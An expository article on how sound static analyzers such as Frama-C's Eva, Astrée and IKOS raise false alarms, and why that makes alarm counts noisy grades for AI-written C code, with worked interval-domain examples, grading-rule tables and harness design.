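# False alarms from sound static analyzers as noise in grading AI-written code

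## What a sound analyzer reports and how the report becomes a grade

A static analyzer examines a program's source code without running it. Many analyzers search for patterns that often signal a mistake, and they miss some mistakes. A *sound* analyzer, under its stated assumptions, reports every place where an error of the kinds it checks could occur. Engineers use sound analyzers mostly on C code for aircraft, cars and nuclear plants. Well-known examples are Eva, part of the open-source platform Frama-C from the French research institute CEA List; Astrée, a commercial tool from AbsInt; and NASA's IKOS.

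Large language models (LLMs) write C code, and people who compare models or decide whether to accept their output need a way to grade it. A sound analyzer is an attractive grader because it covers all inputs at once, while tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. But it also raises false alarms, which are warnings about errors that cannot happen, so a grade based on alarms mixes faults in the code with limits of the analysis.

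### Runtime errors and undefined behavior

The following C function should return the mean of `n` integers.

```c
int mean(const int *a, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++)
        sum += a[i];
    return sum / n;
}
```

The loop condition should be `i < n`, because the current one makes the last pass read one element beyond the end of the array. If a caller passes 0 for `n`, the return line divides by zero. If the numbers are large, `sum` can exceed 2,147,483,647, the largest value an `int` can hold on common machines. Each of these is a *runtime error*, an operation that fails or has no defined meaning when the program runs.

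The C standard gives no meaning to any of them. Programmers call this *undefined behavior*, and it lets the compiler produce code that does anything. On a typical PC, an integer division by zero stops the program, but the stray read usually doesn't. Given the array 2, 4, 6, the function adds whatever integer lies next in memory, and if that integer is 0, 1 or 2, the division rounds down to the right answer, 4, and a test passes. *RTE Runtime Error Annotation Generation* (Herrmann, Signoles and Blanchard, 2026) points out that on most machines an overflowing sum wraps round to a negative number, but that the standard permits a crash and an attacker may be able to exploit the wrong value to run their own code.

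### What an alarm means, and what its absence proves

Eva, Astrée and IKOS all rely on abstract interpretation. At each point in the program, the analyzer computes for each variable a set that contains every value the variable can take there. The set may also contain values the variable can never take. The *abstract domain* determines which kinds of set the analyzer can represent, such as intervals. To check a division, the analyzer tests whether the divisor's set contains zero. If it does not, no execution can divide by zero there. Otherwise, the analyzer emits an *alarm*, a report that it could not rule out a runtime error at that place.

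In an example from Eva's manual, *The Eva plug-in* (Bühler, Cuoq and colleagues, 2026), a program declares an array of ten elements, numbered 0 to 9, and a loop writes to element `i` for every `i` from 0 to 8+2 inclusive. Eva prints an out-of-bounds alarm for the line that writes to the array, along with the condition it could not prove, `i < 10`. The alarm is true because the loop's eleventh pass writes to element 10, which does not exist.

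The function `mean` can also trigger an alarm that does not point to a real error. Besides division by zero, signed division can fail only when the smallest `int` is divided by −1, because the result is one too large for the type. This cannot happen in `mean`, because when `n` is −1 the loop never runs and `sum` is still 0. But an analyzer that stores separate intervals for `sum` and `n` does not record that connection. Its intervals allow `sum` to be the smallest `int` while `n` is −1, so it raises an alarm. This is a *false alarm*, an alarm at a place where no execution within the stated assumptions can fail.

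A false alarm can have the same wording as a true one. The Eva manual's tutorial analyzes the reference code of the cryptographic hash function Skein-256. The first run on the full source yields a false alarm about a possible read of uninitialized memory inside the library. With more precise settings, a single alarm of the same type remains in the short test program that calls the library, and this one is real. The test passes the length of the hash in bytes to a parameter measured in bits, so the library fills only one of the eight bytes that the test then prints. The compiled test had printed eight numbers with no visible error.

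So an alarm marks a possible error, and the absence of alarms proves that the code has none of the errors the analyzer checks for, provided that certain assumptions hold. Some of these concern the *harness*, which is the entry point and the input assumptions used for the analysis. Bühler and colleagues describe an application in which one function sets a flag to 1 and a second function does its work only if the flag is 1. If the user starts the analysis at the second function as though it were the whole program, Eva assumes the flag is 0, treats the work as code that never runs, and reports none of the errors in it. Astrée has a directive that lets the user declare a condition to be true, and the analyzer then relies on it. Library functions add further assumptions, because Eva often uses a written specification in place of their code, and the user has to trust that it matches the real library.

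A proof also covers only the errors the tool checks for. Eva does not check C's strict aliasing rules, which restrict how a program may access one piece of memory through pointers of different types. It also does not check whether the order of two function calls in one expression affects the result. The analyzer itself may contain bugs. According to the release notes in Frama-C's *Latest News*, version 30 fixed a potential unsoundness in Eva and a missing overflow alarm for the remainder operator. Even so, a report without alarms is much stronger evidence than a passed test suite, provided the harness is right.

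### What the tools print

A *site* is a place in the code where a given kind of error could occur, so the analyzer must check it. One line can have several sites. For example, the expression `sum / n` has two, one for division by zero and one for overflow.

Eva prints its alarms as assertions, each with a source line and a condition that would rule out the error. Frama-C gives each assertion a status. *Unknown* means Eva could neither prove nor refute it. *Invalid* means there is definitely a problem, although according to the manual it may be in a missing or incorrect specification instead of the code. Eva's output ends with a summary that gives the number of alarms of each kind and the *coverage*, the share of functions and statements that the analysis reached.

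The summary is easy to misread. A sample in the manual lists 143 alarms: 71 for integer overflow, 64 for uninitialized reads and 8 for conversions from floating point to integer. It also gives a statement coverage of 93%, but only for the 6 functions that Eva analyzed, out of 44 in the source. According to the last line, Eva proved 100% of the logical properties it reached. Those properties are 11 function preconditions and do not include the 143 alarms, so a script that used this percentage as the grade would give the program full marks.

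For the same reason, a program is *clean* only if the analyzer analyzed it completely and raised no alarms. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026) ran Eva on 355 C files and successfully analyzed 145 of them (40.8%). Their results list zero alarms for each of the 210 failures, so the mean is 0.12 alarms per file over all files but 0.29 over the files that Eva analyzed. Grading by alarms alone would give the failures the same grade as analyzed files with no alarms.

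Astrée lists possible runtime errors, assertion violations and concurrency faults such as data races. Like Eva's, its list mixes true and false alarms. *Formal Runtime Error Detection During Development in the Automotive Industry* (Hecking-Harbusch, Quante and Schlund, 2023) describes the use of Astrée at Bosch on single modules of car software. The framework generates a harness that calls a module's public functions in every possible order with every possible input, then narrows those inputs with contracts, which are formal statements of what a function requires and guarantees.

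IKOS gives each check one of four verdicts: safe, definite error, warning (the analyzer could not decide) or unreachable. Its summary gives the total for each verdict, which makes IKOS the most convenient of the three for counting both the sites it proved safe and the sites it did not.

The current version of Frama-C is 33.0, released on July 24, 2026. The package page *frama-c* lists its licence as LGPL 2.1. AbsInt sells Astrée under a proprietary licence and numbers its releases by year and month, so 23.10 is the October 2023 release. NASA distributes the 3.x series of IKOS under its own open-source agreement.

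Frama-C also contains RTE, a plug-in whose output looks like Eva's but has a different meaning. RTE writes an assertion at each operation that could fail, without computing sets of values. It simplifies constant expressions, so it omits conditions that are trivially true and can mark some others as invalid. It leaves the rest for another plug-in to prove, either Eva or WP, a prover that turns each condition into a logical formula and passes it to automatic solvers. Herrmann and colleagues warn that proving these assertions is much harder than generating them and that automatic proof may not succeed.

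An unproved RTE assertion is therefore a failed proof, which is not evidence of a bug. The solver may have run out of time, or the user may have left out something that WP needs. Frama-C's website explains that WP requires function contracts and other annotations such as loop invariants, which are conditions that hold on every pass through a loop. The total number of RTE assertions is even less informative, since it grows with the number of operations that can cause runtime errors, whether or not they are safe in that code.

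### Three grading rules

Suppose an analyzer examines a program with 200 sites, proves 194 safe and raises an alarm at each of the other 6. There are three simple ways to turn this report into a grade.

| Rule | How it works | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Pass only if clean | One alarm is enough to fail the program | Fail |
| Alarm count | Add up the alarms; fewer is better | 6 |
| Proved share | Divide the sites proved safe by all sites: 194/200 | 97% |

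The same program fails outright or scores 97%, and neither grade reveals whether it has six bugs or none.

The number of alarms can also be higher or lower than the number of mistakes. In one of the manual's examples, a program divides by `x * y` and on the next line takes a remainder by `x`. Eva raises an alarm on both lines, although `x` cannot be zero if `x * y` is nonzero. A serious bug early in a program can prevent alarms about the code after it, because Eva stops following a path where it is certain of an error.

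Calculating the proved share requires the total number of sites, which Eva's summary does not give. A grader can take the total from RTE, but then has to decide what counts as one site. For an access to a known array, RTE writes two assertions, one for each end of the array, and by default it omits assertions that are trivially true. The grader also has to leave sites that the analysis never reached out of the proved count. If the analysis in the invented example had stopped before reaching 50 of the 200 sites, and had raised its 6 alarms among the other 150, it would have proved only 144 sites safe, or 72%. Subtracting only the alarms from the total would give 97%.

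### Present use on AI-written code

Very few published benchmarks, if any, grade AI-written C by the alarms of Eva, Astrée or IKOS. Studies of AI-written C and C++ mostly use analyzers with no claim to soundness. *LLM-CSEC* (2025), for instance, assesses code from ten models with the security scanners CodeQL, Snyk Code and CodeShield. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) combines the Clang static analyzer with test suites and manual inspection of contributions to open-source projects. The inspection was necessary because some contributions passed every test without making the intended fix. In *Helping LLMs Improve Code Generation Using Feedback from Testing and Static Analysis* (2024), the analyzer Infer finds no vulnerability in 87% to 96% of the generated code. Infer can report false issues and miss real ones, as the paper notes, so a report without alarms doesn't prove that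 the code has no vulnerabilities.

The choice of tool can reverse a comparison. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) checked 8,918 C++ programs written by three open-weight models and by human programmers. AI and human code looked equally safe under the static analyzers cppcheck and clang-tidy. Sanitizers, which detect errors while a program runs, showed that the models' code was about twice as likely as human code to commit a confirmed violation. ESBMC, a bounded model checker that examines all executions up to a set length, flagged human code more often among the programs it could decide.

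Frama-C does appear as a grader, but through WP. *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (2024) used LLMs to write C for vehicles and Frama-C to verify it against formal specifications. Beg and colleagues describe a related tool, VeCoGen, which revises generated programs until one satisfies its specification and solved 13 of 15 programming problems. *CASP* (Hertzberg, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2025) applied an equally strict rule to build a dataset from public C files, counting a file as verified only if WP proved every goal, including the assertions from RTE. Of 1,180 files, 292 passed unchanged. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then tried to repair the failures, given the unproved goals, in up to seven rounds. Another 177 files passed, with WP supplying both the feedback and the final grade.

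Other researchers use analyzers only as feedback. In *Seeking Specifications* (2025), an LLM receives Eva's report while it writes specifications for existing C code, and it tends to turn the alarms into preconditions that exclude the reported errors. Stiévenart, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested feedback on new Python code in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. Whenever their analyzer raised an alert, they rolled back the generation and showed the model the finding. When an alert contradicted the task, models tended to follow the alert and break the program. A false alarm used as feedback can do more harm than one in a grade because it can change the code.

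Eva can also filter another tool's warnings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. EVIDENT has an LLM write a harness for each warning and discards the warning only if the harness passes a set of checks and Eva then rules out the error. Depending on the LLM, it discarded 78 to 102 of the false alarms and none of the confirmed bugs. Versions that left the final decision to GPT-5.5 discarded more false alarms, but also 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs.

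In EVIDENT, an LLM writes the harness, and the researchers want to judge the driver code. A harness that restricts inputs too much can hide bugs in the driver. In one driver, for example, an attacker can set a certain input to any value, while normal use keeps it between 0 and 16. The LLM might write only the normal range into the harness. Eva would then correctly prove that an error can't occur within that range, even though the real driver contains the error. EVIDENT's checks look for such restrictions, but Li and colleagues do not claim that the checks catch every harness that hides a bug.

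## Why correct code draws alarms

An analyzer raises a false alarm when its set of possible values for a variable includes one that would cause an error but that the variable never takes. Intervals, the simplest widely used abstract domain for numbers, show how such values get into the sets. The analyzer stores a smallest and a largest possible value for each variable, written [l..u], and updates them at each statement.

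### Assignments

The analyzer evaluates the right-hand side of an assignment using intervals instead of numbers. If `x` lies in [3..9], then `x - 2` lies in [1..7], which is exact. To subtract one interval from another, the analyzer subtracts the second interval's upper bound from the first's lower bound to get the new lower bound, and the second's lower bound from the first's upper bound to get the new upper bound. To multiply two intervals, it multiplies each endpoint of one by each endpoint of the other and keeps the smallest and largest of the four products as the new bounds.

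These rules treat the two operands as independent, which is wrong if the same variable appears in both. Bühler and colleagues give the example of `x * x` with `x` in [-10..10]. The rules multiply −10 by 10 to get the lower bound, so the result is [-100..100], although a square is never negative and the true range is [0..100]. If the program then divides by `x * x + 1`, the analyzer computes [-99..101] for the divisor and raises an alarm because that range includes zero, even though the real divisor is at least 1. *Analyzing Program Analyses* (Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato, 2015) gives a simpler example in which `x` is in [1..2] and the expression `x + x * (-1)` evaluates to [-1..1], though it is always 0.

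The same thing happens with two variables whose values depend on each other. Intervals are a *non-relational* domain: they record no connection between variables, as with `sum` and `n` in the function `mean`. The Eva manual illustrates this with a sorted table `t` of twelve numbers, from 0 to 89. The program picks an index `i` between 0 and 10 and subtracts `t[i]` from `t[i+1]`. Because the table is sorted, the difference is never negative, and for the numbers in the manual it lies between 0 and 34. The analyzer, however, computes [0..55] for `t[i]` and [1..89] for `t[i+1]`, and then subtracts the intervals:

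- lower bound: 1 − 55 = −54
- upper bound: 89 − 0 = 89

To get −54, the program would have to read `t[i+1]` from the start of the table and `t[i]` from near its end, with the same `i`. If the program used the difference as an array index, the analyzer would warn about a negative index.

### Branches and joins

At a condition, the analyzer narrows the intervals separately for each branch. With `x` in [-10..10], the test `x > 3` leaves [4..10] in the branch where it holds and [-10..3] in the other. Both are exact, because the test cuts the interval in two. A test that removes a single value from the middle works less well. Black and Walia (2020), in *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, a report on an evaluation of Astrée and Frama-C by the US standards agency NIST, give this example:

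```c
int x = readInput();
if (x != 0)
    x = 1776 / x;
```

The input can be any `int`, so after the test `x can be any `int` except 0. But the smallest interval that contains all those values runs from the most negative `int` to the largest, so it includes 0. The analyzer therefore raises a division-by-zero alarm, just as it would without the test.

Where two branches meet, the analyzer *joins* their results by taking, for each variable, the smallest interval that contains the intervals from both branches. *Abstract Extensionality* (Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a program that sets `y` to 1 if `x` is 1, and to 3 otherwise. After the join, `y` lies in [1..3], which includes 2, a value that neither branch assigns. The join also loses the fact that `y` is 1 exactly when `x` is 1. If the next statement divides by `y - 2`, the real divisor is −1 or 1, but the analyzer raises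 an alarm because its interval for the divisor, [-1..1], includes 0.

The analyzer could avoid this loss by keeping the branches separate, but each `if` can double the number of cases, so twenty in a row can produce more than a million. Analyzers can keep a limited number of cases separate, which slows the analysis by an amount that depends on the settings.

### Loops and widening

For a loop, the analyzer evaluates the body once, joins the result with the values from before the loop, and repeats this until the intervals stop growing. A counter that runs to a million would take a million rounds, and the interval for a counter without a limit might never stop growing. To guarantee that the analysis ends, the analyzer uses *widening*, which replaces a bound that keeps growing with a much larger one, in the simplest version infinity. It then checks that another pass adds no new values.

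*Abstract Interpretation using a Language of Symbolic Approximation* (Lemerre and Bardin, 2017) describes widening as guessing a loop invariant from the first few passes. Many guesses can fit those passes. For example, if a variable is 5 before the loop and 10 after one pass, the loop may be doubling it or adding 5 each time.

The Eva manual shows a loop for which the guess is too large. Two variables, `i` and `y`, start at 0. Each pass adds 1 to `i` and calls a function `c` with the new value. If the call returns a nonzero value, the program sets `y` to twice `i`. The loop repeats while `i` is less than 100.

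The analyzer has no information about the function `c`, so it must allow for both outcomes of the `if` on every pass. On the last pass `i` is 100, so the most precise correct result for `y` is an even number between 0 and 200. Without special instructions, Eva's result is an even number between 0 and 256.

The first passes give `y` an upper bound of 2, then 4, and so on, until widening raises it past 200. Later passes cannot lower the bound because `y` keeps its old value whenever `c(i)` is false, so if 256 was possible before a pass, it is still possible afterward. The counter `i` does not have this problem because the loop condition limits it again on every pass, while no condition limits `y`. If the program later reads element `y` of an array with 201 elements, every access is valid, but the interval extends past the end of the array, so the analyzer raises an alarm. The user can prevent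 this by having Eva analyze the hundred passes one by one.

In this loop, widening missed the right interval, but in other loops intervals cannot express the fact needed to avoid a false alarm. In an example from Giacobazzi and colleagues, `x` starts at 9 and `y` at 0, and each pass subtracts 1 from `x` and adds 1 to `y` as long as `x` is positive. At the end, `y` is 9 because `x + y` always equals 9, which is a relation between two variables. With intervals, the test on `x` has no effect on `y`, so even without widening the analyzer can find only that `y` is at least 0, with no upper limit. In C, it would raise an overflow alarm on the statement that adds 1 to `y`, although `y` never exceeds 9.

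### The check at the site

The interval check works better for some kinds of error than for others. For an access to an array of ten elements, the bad index values, those below 0 or above 9, lie outside the ends of the safe range, so an interval with exact end points gives the right answer. For a division, the bad value is 0, which often lies between values that do occur. In the example with `y - 2`, the interval [-1..1] has exact end points but still draws an alarm because it contains 0. A program can therefore draw a false division alarm even if the analyzer has computed the best possible interval at every step.

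### One division written in two ways

The programmer can write NIST's guarded division with two branches:

```c
int x = readInput();
if (x > 0)
    x = 1776 / x;
else if (x < 0)
    x = 1776 / x;
```

This program does the same as the original for every input. Both leave 0 unchanged and divide 1776 by any other input. But the new tests split the range at zero, while the original test only removed zero from the middle. In the first branch, `x` lies between 1 and the largest `int`, and in the second, between the most negative `int` and −1. Neither interval contains 0, so a plain interval analysis raises no alarm.

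Suppose each version is part of a program with 199 other sites, all of which the analyzer proves safe. If we count only the division-by-zero check at each division, the original has 200 sites and the rewritten version has 201.

| Grading rule | One test, `x != 0` | Two branches |
|---|---|---|
| Pass only if clean | Fail | Pass |
| Alarm count | 1 | 0 |
| Proved share | 199/200 (99.5%) | 201/201 (100%) |

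Most reviewers would probably prefer the original, which is shorter and does not repeat the division. The other version gets a better grade because of the shape of the sets in the abstract domain.

This comparison uses only the interval domain. Real tools combine it with other domains, and some of the examples above then draw no alarm.

### What real tools add

By default, Eva stores a set of up to eight integers exactly. If the input in NIST's example could only lie between −3 and 3, Eva would store the seven values separately, and the test could remove the 0. For larger sets it uses an interval, optionally with a remainder, as in "an even number between 0 and 256". None of these forms can describe every `int` except 0, so for unrestricted input the proof requires an additional domain or a separate analysis of the positive and negative cases.

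The additional domains mostly store relations. The *octagon* domain, for instance, stores limits on the sum or difference of two variables. Giacobazzi and colleagues show that it finds the exact result, 9, for the loop in which `x` falls as `y` rises. Eva offers octagons and several other domains as options.

Each domain handles particular forms of code, so the way the programmer writes a calculation still matters. Bühler and colleagues document several cases:

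- **A test with a side effect.** Frama-C translates `if (x++ <= 10)` into three steps: copy `x` to a temporary variable, increase `x`, and test the copy. The test narrows the copy but leaves the interval of `x` as it was, unless the user has enabled a domain that stores equalities.
- **A test on an array element.** If a program checks that `u[i]` is less than 8 and then uses `u[i]` as an index into an array of ten elements, Eva raises an alarm by default, because it cannot attach the result of the test to `u[i]`. A domain called *symbolic locations* solves this.
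- **A helper function.** By default, Eva drops octagon relations when it enters a function and again when it returns. Moving part of a calculation into a function can therefore bring back an alarm that the octagon domain had prevented.
- **A counter outside the function.** The *gauges* domain relates variables to the number of passes through a loop, but only if they are local variables. It does not track a counter in a global variable or a field of a structure.

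Programmers often store the result of a comparison in a variable and test that variable later, as a matter of style. Lemerre and Bardin note that practical analyzers need special symbolic domains to handle this. Those domains in turn lose information at assignments, joins and widening. For example, if a domain has recorded that `y` equals `2 * x` and the program then overwrites `x`, the domain usually has to discard the relation.

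### What undecidability rules out

Better domains can remove any particular false alarm, but no analyzer can remove all of them. If a program commits no runtime error and a division by zero is added as its last statement, the division happens only if the rest of the program finishes. An analyzer that raised an alarm exactly when an error can happen would therefore show whether each such program finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it.

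Rice's theorem extends the result to every nontrivial property of what programs compute. Black and Walia cite it to explain why NIST did not require tools to report all bugs without false positives. NIST instead required tools to give a definite answer at 75% or more of the relevant sites, for at least one type of error.

An analyzer that is sound, works without human help and always finishes must therefore raise false alarms on some correct programs. Tools can avoid this by giving up one of these properties. Many bug finders give up soundness, and provers such as WP require annotations from the user.

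Strictly speaking, the theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. A program on a real computer has a finite number of states, so a tool could in principle examine all of them, but in practice there are far too many. Bühler and colleagues estimate that testing a function on every pair of 32-bit integers would take 600 years, even if each run took a billionth of a second.

### What the completeness results add

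Undecidability implies that some correct programs draw alarms, but not which ones. A more specific theory compares the analyzer's result with the best result its domain could express. Let S be a set of possible inputs, P(S) the set of results the program actually produces from them, and α(S) the smallest interval that contains S. Let P♯ be the analyzer's version of the program, which maps intervals to intervals. The analysis is sound if P♯(α(S)) always contains α(P(S)). It is *complete* for the program if the two are equal for every S, which means it loses only the information that the domain cannot express.

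Giacobazzi and colleagues prove that if the analysis is complete for a program, and the domain can express the safety condition exactly, then every alarm about that condition is true. Intervals can express "the index is at most 9" but not "the divisor is not 0", so division can draw false alarms even under a complete analysis.

By this definition, joins lose nothing. The smallest interval containing 1 and 3 is [1..3], so the join is as precise as the domain allows. Giacobazzi and colleagues attribute all incompleteness to assignments and tests, and remark that this contradicts a common belief among specialists. The extra values a join adds, such as 2 here, cause problems only when a later statement or check uses them.

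Two loops from Bruni and colleagues show how a test can lose precision. Both start with `x` at 10 and end with `x` at 0:

```c
while (x > 0) x = x - 1;    /* steps of one */
while (x > 1) x = x - 2;    /* steps of two */
```

With steps of one, the analyzer computes that `x` lies in [0..10] during the loop. The loop ends when `x` is at most 0, which leaves exactly 0. With steps of two, the interval during the loop is again [0..10], but the loop ends when `x` is at most 1, which leaves [0..1]. The value 1 never occurs, because `x` goes from 2 directly to 0. Giacobazzi and colleagues trace this kind of lost precision to a gap in the real values at the point where the loop test cuts the interval. If the next statement divides by `x - 1`, the real divisor is −1 in both programs, but only the program with steps of two draws an alarm. Eva's remainder information would prevent this alarm because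 it can record that `x` is even.

Neither loop is inherently easier to analyze. Giacobazzi and colleagues also compare `y * z` with `y * (z - 1) + y`, which both equal 6 when `y = 2` and `z = 3`. Intervals give the exact answer for both. A domain that stores only the sign of each variable finds that `y * z` is positive, but it cannot determine whether `z - 1` is positive or zero, so it ends with no information about the second expression. If the program then divides by the result, the second version draws an alarm. The domain, as well as the code, therefore affects which of two equivalent programs looks worse.

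These pairs are instances of a general rule. Giacobazzi and colleagues prove that every nontrivial domain, meaning one that approximates but doesn't always return "don't know", is incomplete for infinitely many programs. Bruni and colleagues prove that for every such domain, there are two programs that compute the same function but get different analysis results. For most standard domains, they also give a procedure that turns any program with a complete analysis into an equivalent one that draws false alarms. They had code obfuscation in mind, which makes analysis difficult on purpose, but ordinary code can have the same structure by accident.

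Some imprecision comes from what the program computes, and rewriting the code cannot remove it. Suppose a function squares its argument, and its callers pass only −1 or 1. The result is always 1. An interval analysis of the function starts from [-1..1], which includes 0. Since the square of 0 is 0, every sound analysis that starts there must include 0 in the result, however the programmer writes the squaring. *Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) studies completeness for one fixed set of inputs, meaning that the analysis loses no precision on that set. It proves that no algorithm can list all the programs for which the analysis is complete if the domain is nontrivial and cannot represent the set exactly, as intervals cannot represent the set of −1 and 1.

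### Consequences for grading

Two programs with the same behavior can get different grades because of something as small as the step of a loop or the use of a temporary variable. Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, calls some incomplete methods brittle because they succeed or fail depending on seemingly unimportant details of the program. When two models solve the same task correctly, a difference in their alarm counts may reflect only such details.

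Programs with different behavior can also get the same grade. Bruni and colleagues add a third loop, which starts with `x` at −9 and adds 2 as long as `x` is negative. It ends with `x` at 1, and the interval analysis again gives [0..1]. If the program then divides 100 by `x`, the division is safe after this loop but fails on every run after the loop that counts down from 10 in steps of two, because that loop ends with `x` at 0. A plain interval analysis raises the same alarm in both cases, with the same interval for the divisor, so a grader who sees only the report cannot tell the correct program from the broken one.

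Rewriting submissions into a form that suits the analyzer before grading can remove the effect of style for particular patterns. A script could, for example, replace a test for `x != 0` with two branches. But Bruni and colleagues prove that, for infinitely many domains, no algorithm can turn every program that draws false alarms into an equivalent one that does not.

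## When an alarm on working code is not false

Even when a program passes all its tests, the analysis may be precise and an alarm correct under the rules the analyzer applies. Some of those rules go beyond the C standard, and an option can switch them off. The analyzer may also allow inputs that the task excludes, which a better harness can rule out. Sometimes the program has undefined behavior that the tests do not reveal, and only a change to the code can remove it.

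### What counts as an error

This function, from Eva's manual, adds two floating-point numbers:

```c
double sum(double a, double b) {
    return a + b;
}
```

A C program that adds two numbers and then checks whether the result is infinite is correct, but Eva raises an alarm on the addition. If both numbers are very large, the result is infinity, a special value that stands for a number too large to store. Another special value, NaN ("not a number"), results from operations such as 0.0 divided by 0.0. Eva treats both values as errors by default, although producing them is not undefined behavior, as *Frama-C/Eva in SATE VI with Juliet 1.3* (Maroneze, 2018) points out.

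For integers, the defaults are closer to the standard. Eva raises an alarm on signed overflow but not on unsigned overflow, because the standard defines the unsigned result, which wraps around to zero and continues from there. Hash functions and encryption code often rely on this. Eva also raises no alarm on conversions to a narrower type, such as `(short) n`, which keeps only the lowest 16 bits of `n` on common machines.

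Users can change most of these rules. The table lists the main ones, based on the Frama-C user manual and on Bühler and colleagues.

| Operation | Undefined in C? | Eva's default | Option that reverses it | Effect of the option on the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point result is infinite or NaN | No | Alarm | `-warn-special-float none` | Numerical code stops losing points for legal results |
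| Signed overflow | Yes | Alarm | `-no-warn-signed-overflow` | Code with a real error can pass |
| Unsigned overflow | No | No alarm | `-warn-unsigned-overflow` | Hash and encryption code loses points |
| Conversion to a narrower integer type | No | No alarm | `-warn-signed-downcast`, `-warn-unsigned-downcast` | Code that drops high bits on purpose loses points |
| Left shift of a negative number | Yes | Alarm | `-no-warn-left-shift-negative` | Code with a real error can pass |
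| Right shift of a negative number | No, the compiler defines the result | No alarm | `-warn-right-shift-negative` | Code that relies on the compiler's choice loses points |
| Index beyond an inner array, such as `t[0][12]` | Yes | Alarm | `-unsafe-arrays` | Some overruns inside a larger object pass |
| Moving a pointer outside its object without using it | Yes | No alarm | `-warn-invalid-pointer` | Code with a real error loses points |

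The choice of which checks to enable can affect correct code in unexpected places. Maroneze's team at Frama-C ran Eva on Juliet, a large collection of small test programs, and enabled the checks for signed narrowing and unsigned overflow because these count as bugs in some of Juliet's categories. The narrowing check then raised alarms wherever a test stored a large random number in a `char` or `short`, even in tests about something else. The team replaced the random-number macro in those tests to remove the alarms.

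In an array `t` of 10 rows and 10 columns, the element `t[0][12]` does not exist, since row 0 ends at column 9. Eva raises an alarm on this access by default. But the rows lie next to each other in memory, so a typical compiled program reads `t[1][2]` and continues normally. Bühler and colleagues call Eva's default "stricter than necessary" here, but the C committee's response in *Issue 0017.16* supports the alarm. It gives the access `a[1][7]` in an array declared as `a[4][5]` as an example of undefined behavior, while noting that some compilers may give it the obvious meaning. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University includes the same example in its list of undefined behaviors. So this alarm is true even if the program prints the right answer.

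However, Eva does not apply the rule consistently. If the program stores the address of `t[0][12]` in a pointer and then reads through the pointer, Eva raises no alarm by default. Two submissions that read the same memory can therefore get different grades.

Turning the rule off can hide real bugs. The Frama-C manual describes a structure with an integer `a`, an array `b` of two elements, and an integer `c`. With `-unsafe-arrays`, Eva accepts a write to `b[2]` and treats it as a write to `c`. If the programmer went past the end of `b` by mistake, the program overwrites `c` and the grade doesn't reflect the error.

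Eva's default settings are more lenient than the C standard about pointers that leave their object. If `p` points to a single variable, a program may move it one step forward, but a second step is undefined behavior. Eva raises an alarm only if the program then uses the pointer for an invalid access. Frama-C's developers left the check for the move itself off by default because it often duplicates alarms about such accesses, and because most of these pointers are never read again. A default run with no alarms therefore does not rule out this kind of undefined behavior.

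Many types require *alignment*, which means that their values must be stored at addresses that are multiples of a certain number, typically 4 for an `int`. Casting the address of a single character to an `int` pointer can break this rule. Blanchard (2026), in *Pointer alignment verification*, explains that a cast that produces a misaligned pointer is undefined behavior, even if the program never uses the pointer. Many processors handle misaligned reads, though more slowly, so tests often pass. But the compiler may assume that such reads never happen and optimize the code accordingly.

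Frama-C did not detect misaligned pointers until version 32.0, which checks for them by default. When the developers ran the new check on their collection of open-source case studies, most of the new alarms came from pointers whose values Eva already knew only imprecisely. A few were true, but the developers had not yet determined whether those misalignments had any practical effect. Eva is also stricter than the standard when a program converts an address to an integer and then to an `int` pointer. The standard allows the resulting pointer to be misaligned as long as the program doesn't read or write through it, but Eva raises an alarm at the conversion.

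Scores from version 31 and version 32 are therefore not comparable unless the grader disables the new check. The options and the version belong next to every published score. If the score is meant to measure undefined behavior, a reasonable configuration allows infinities and NaN, keeps the alarms for signed overflow and array rows, and enables the check for invalid pointers.

### Which inputs are possible

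Suppose a task asks for a function that computes the mean of 1 to 100 sensor readings, each between 0 and 1,000. With its loop condition corrected, the function `mean` does this:

```c
int mean(const int *a, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        sum += a[i];
    return sum / n;
}
```

A grader can start Eva's analysis at the function itself with the option `-main mean`. Eva then has no information about the arguments except their types. It assumes that `n` can be any `int`, and that `a` is either null or points to the start of an array of two elements, each of which can be any `int`. It also treats parts of this array as possibly invalid, so it raises an alarm for any read from the array.

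Alternatively, the grader can write a harness that describes the inputs in the task:

```c
#include "__fc_builtin.h"

int mean(const int *a, int n);
int readings[100];

void eva_main(void) {
    for (int i = 0; i < 100; i++)
        readings[i] = Frama_C_interval(0, 1000);
    mean(readings, Frama_C_interval(1, 100));
}
```

The function `Frama_C_interval` tells Eva to consider every value in the given range. The analysis now starts at `eva_main`.

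| Operation in `mean` | Function analyzed alone | Function with the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Read `a[i]` | `a` may be null, or `n` may exceed the array's length | `i` is at most 99 and the array has 100 elements |
| Add to `sum` | Two large elements can overflow it | `sum` is at most 100,000 |
| Divide by `n` | `n` may be 0 | `n` is at least 1 |

Every error in the middle column can happen under Eva's assumptions, so a sound analyzer must raise an alarm at each of the three operations. These alarms are true for the function on its own, but they concern inputs that the task excludes. With the harness, no execution can fail, so any remaining alarm is false. Eva may still raise one at the addition, because widening can push the upper bound of `sum` past the largest `int`.

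Options alone can't replace the harness. With `-eva-context-valid-pointers`, Eva assumes that `a` is not null and that the array is valid, and `-eva-context-width 100` gives the array 100 elements. But `n` can still be 0 or 101, because neither option links `n` to the length of the array.

Grading each function alone also rewards precautions that the task does not require. Returning 0 whenever `n` is not positive avoids the division alarm, and checking for a null pointer rules out one cause of the read alarm. But no submission with this signature can read the array without raising the read alarm, because an array's length cannot be determined from a pointer in C. A rule that requires a clean report therefore fails all submissions that read the array, even the correct ones.

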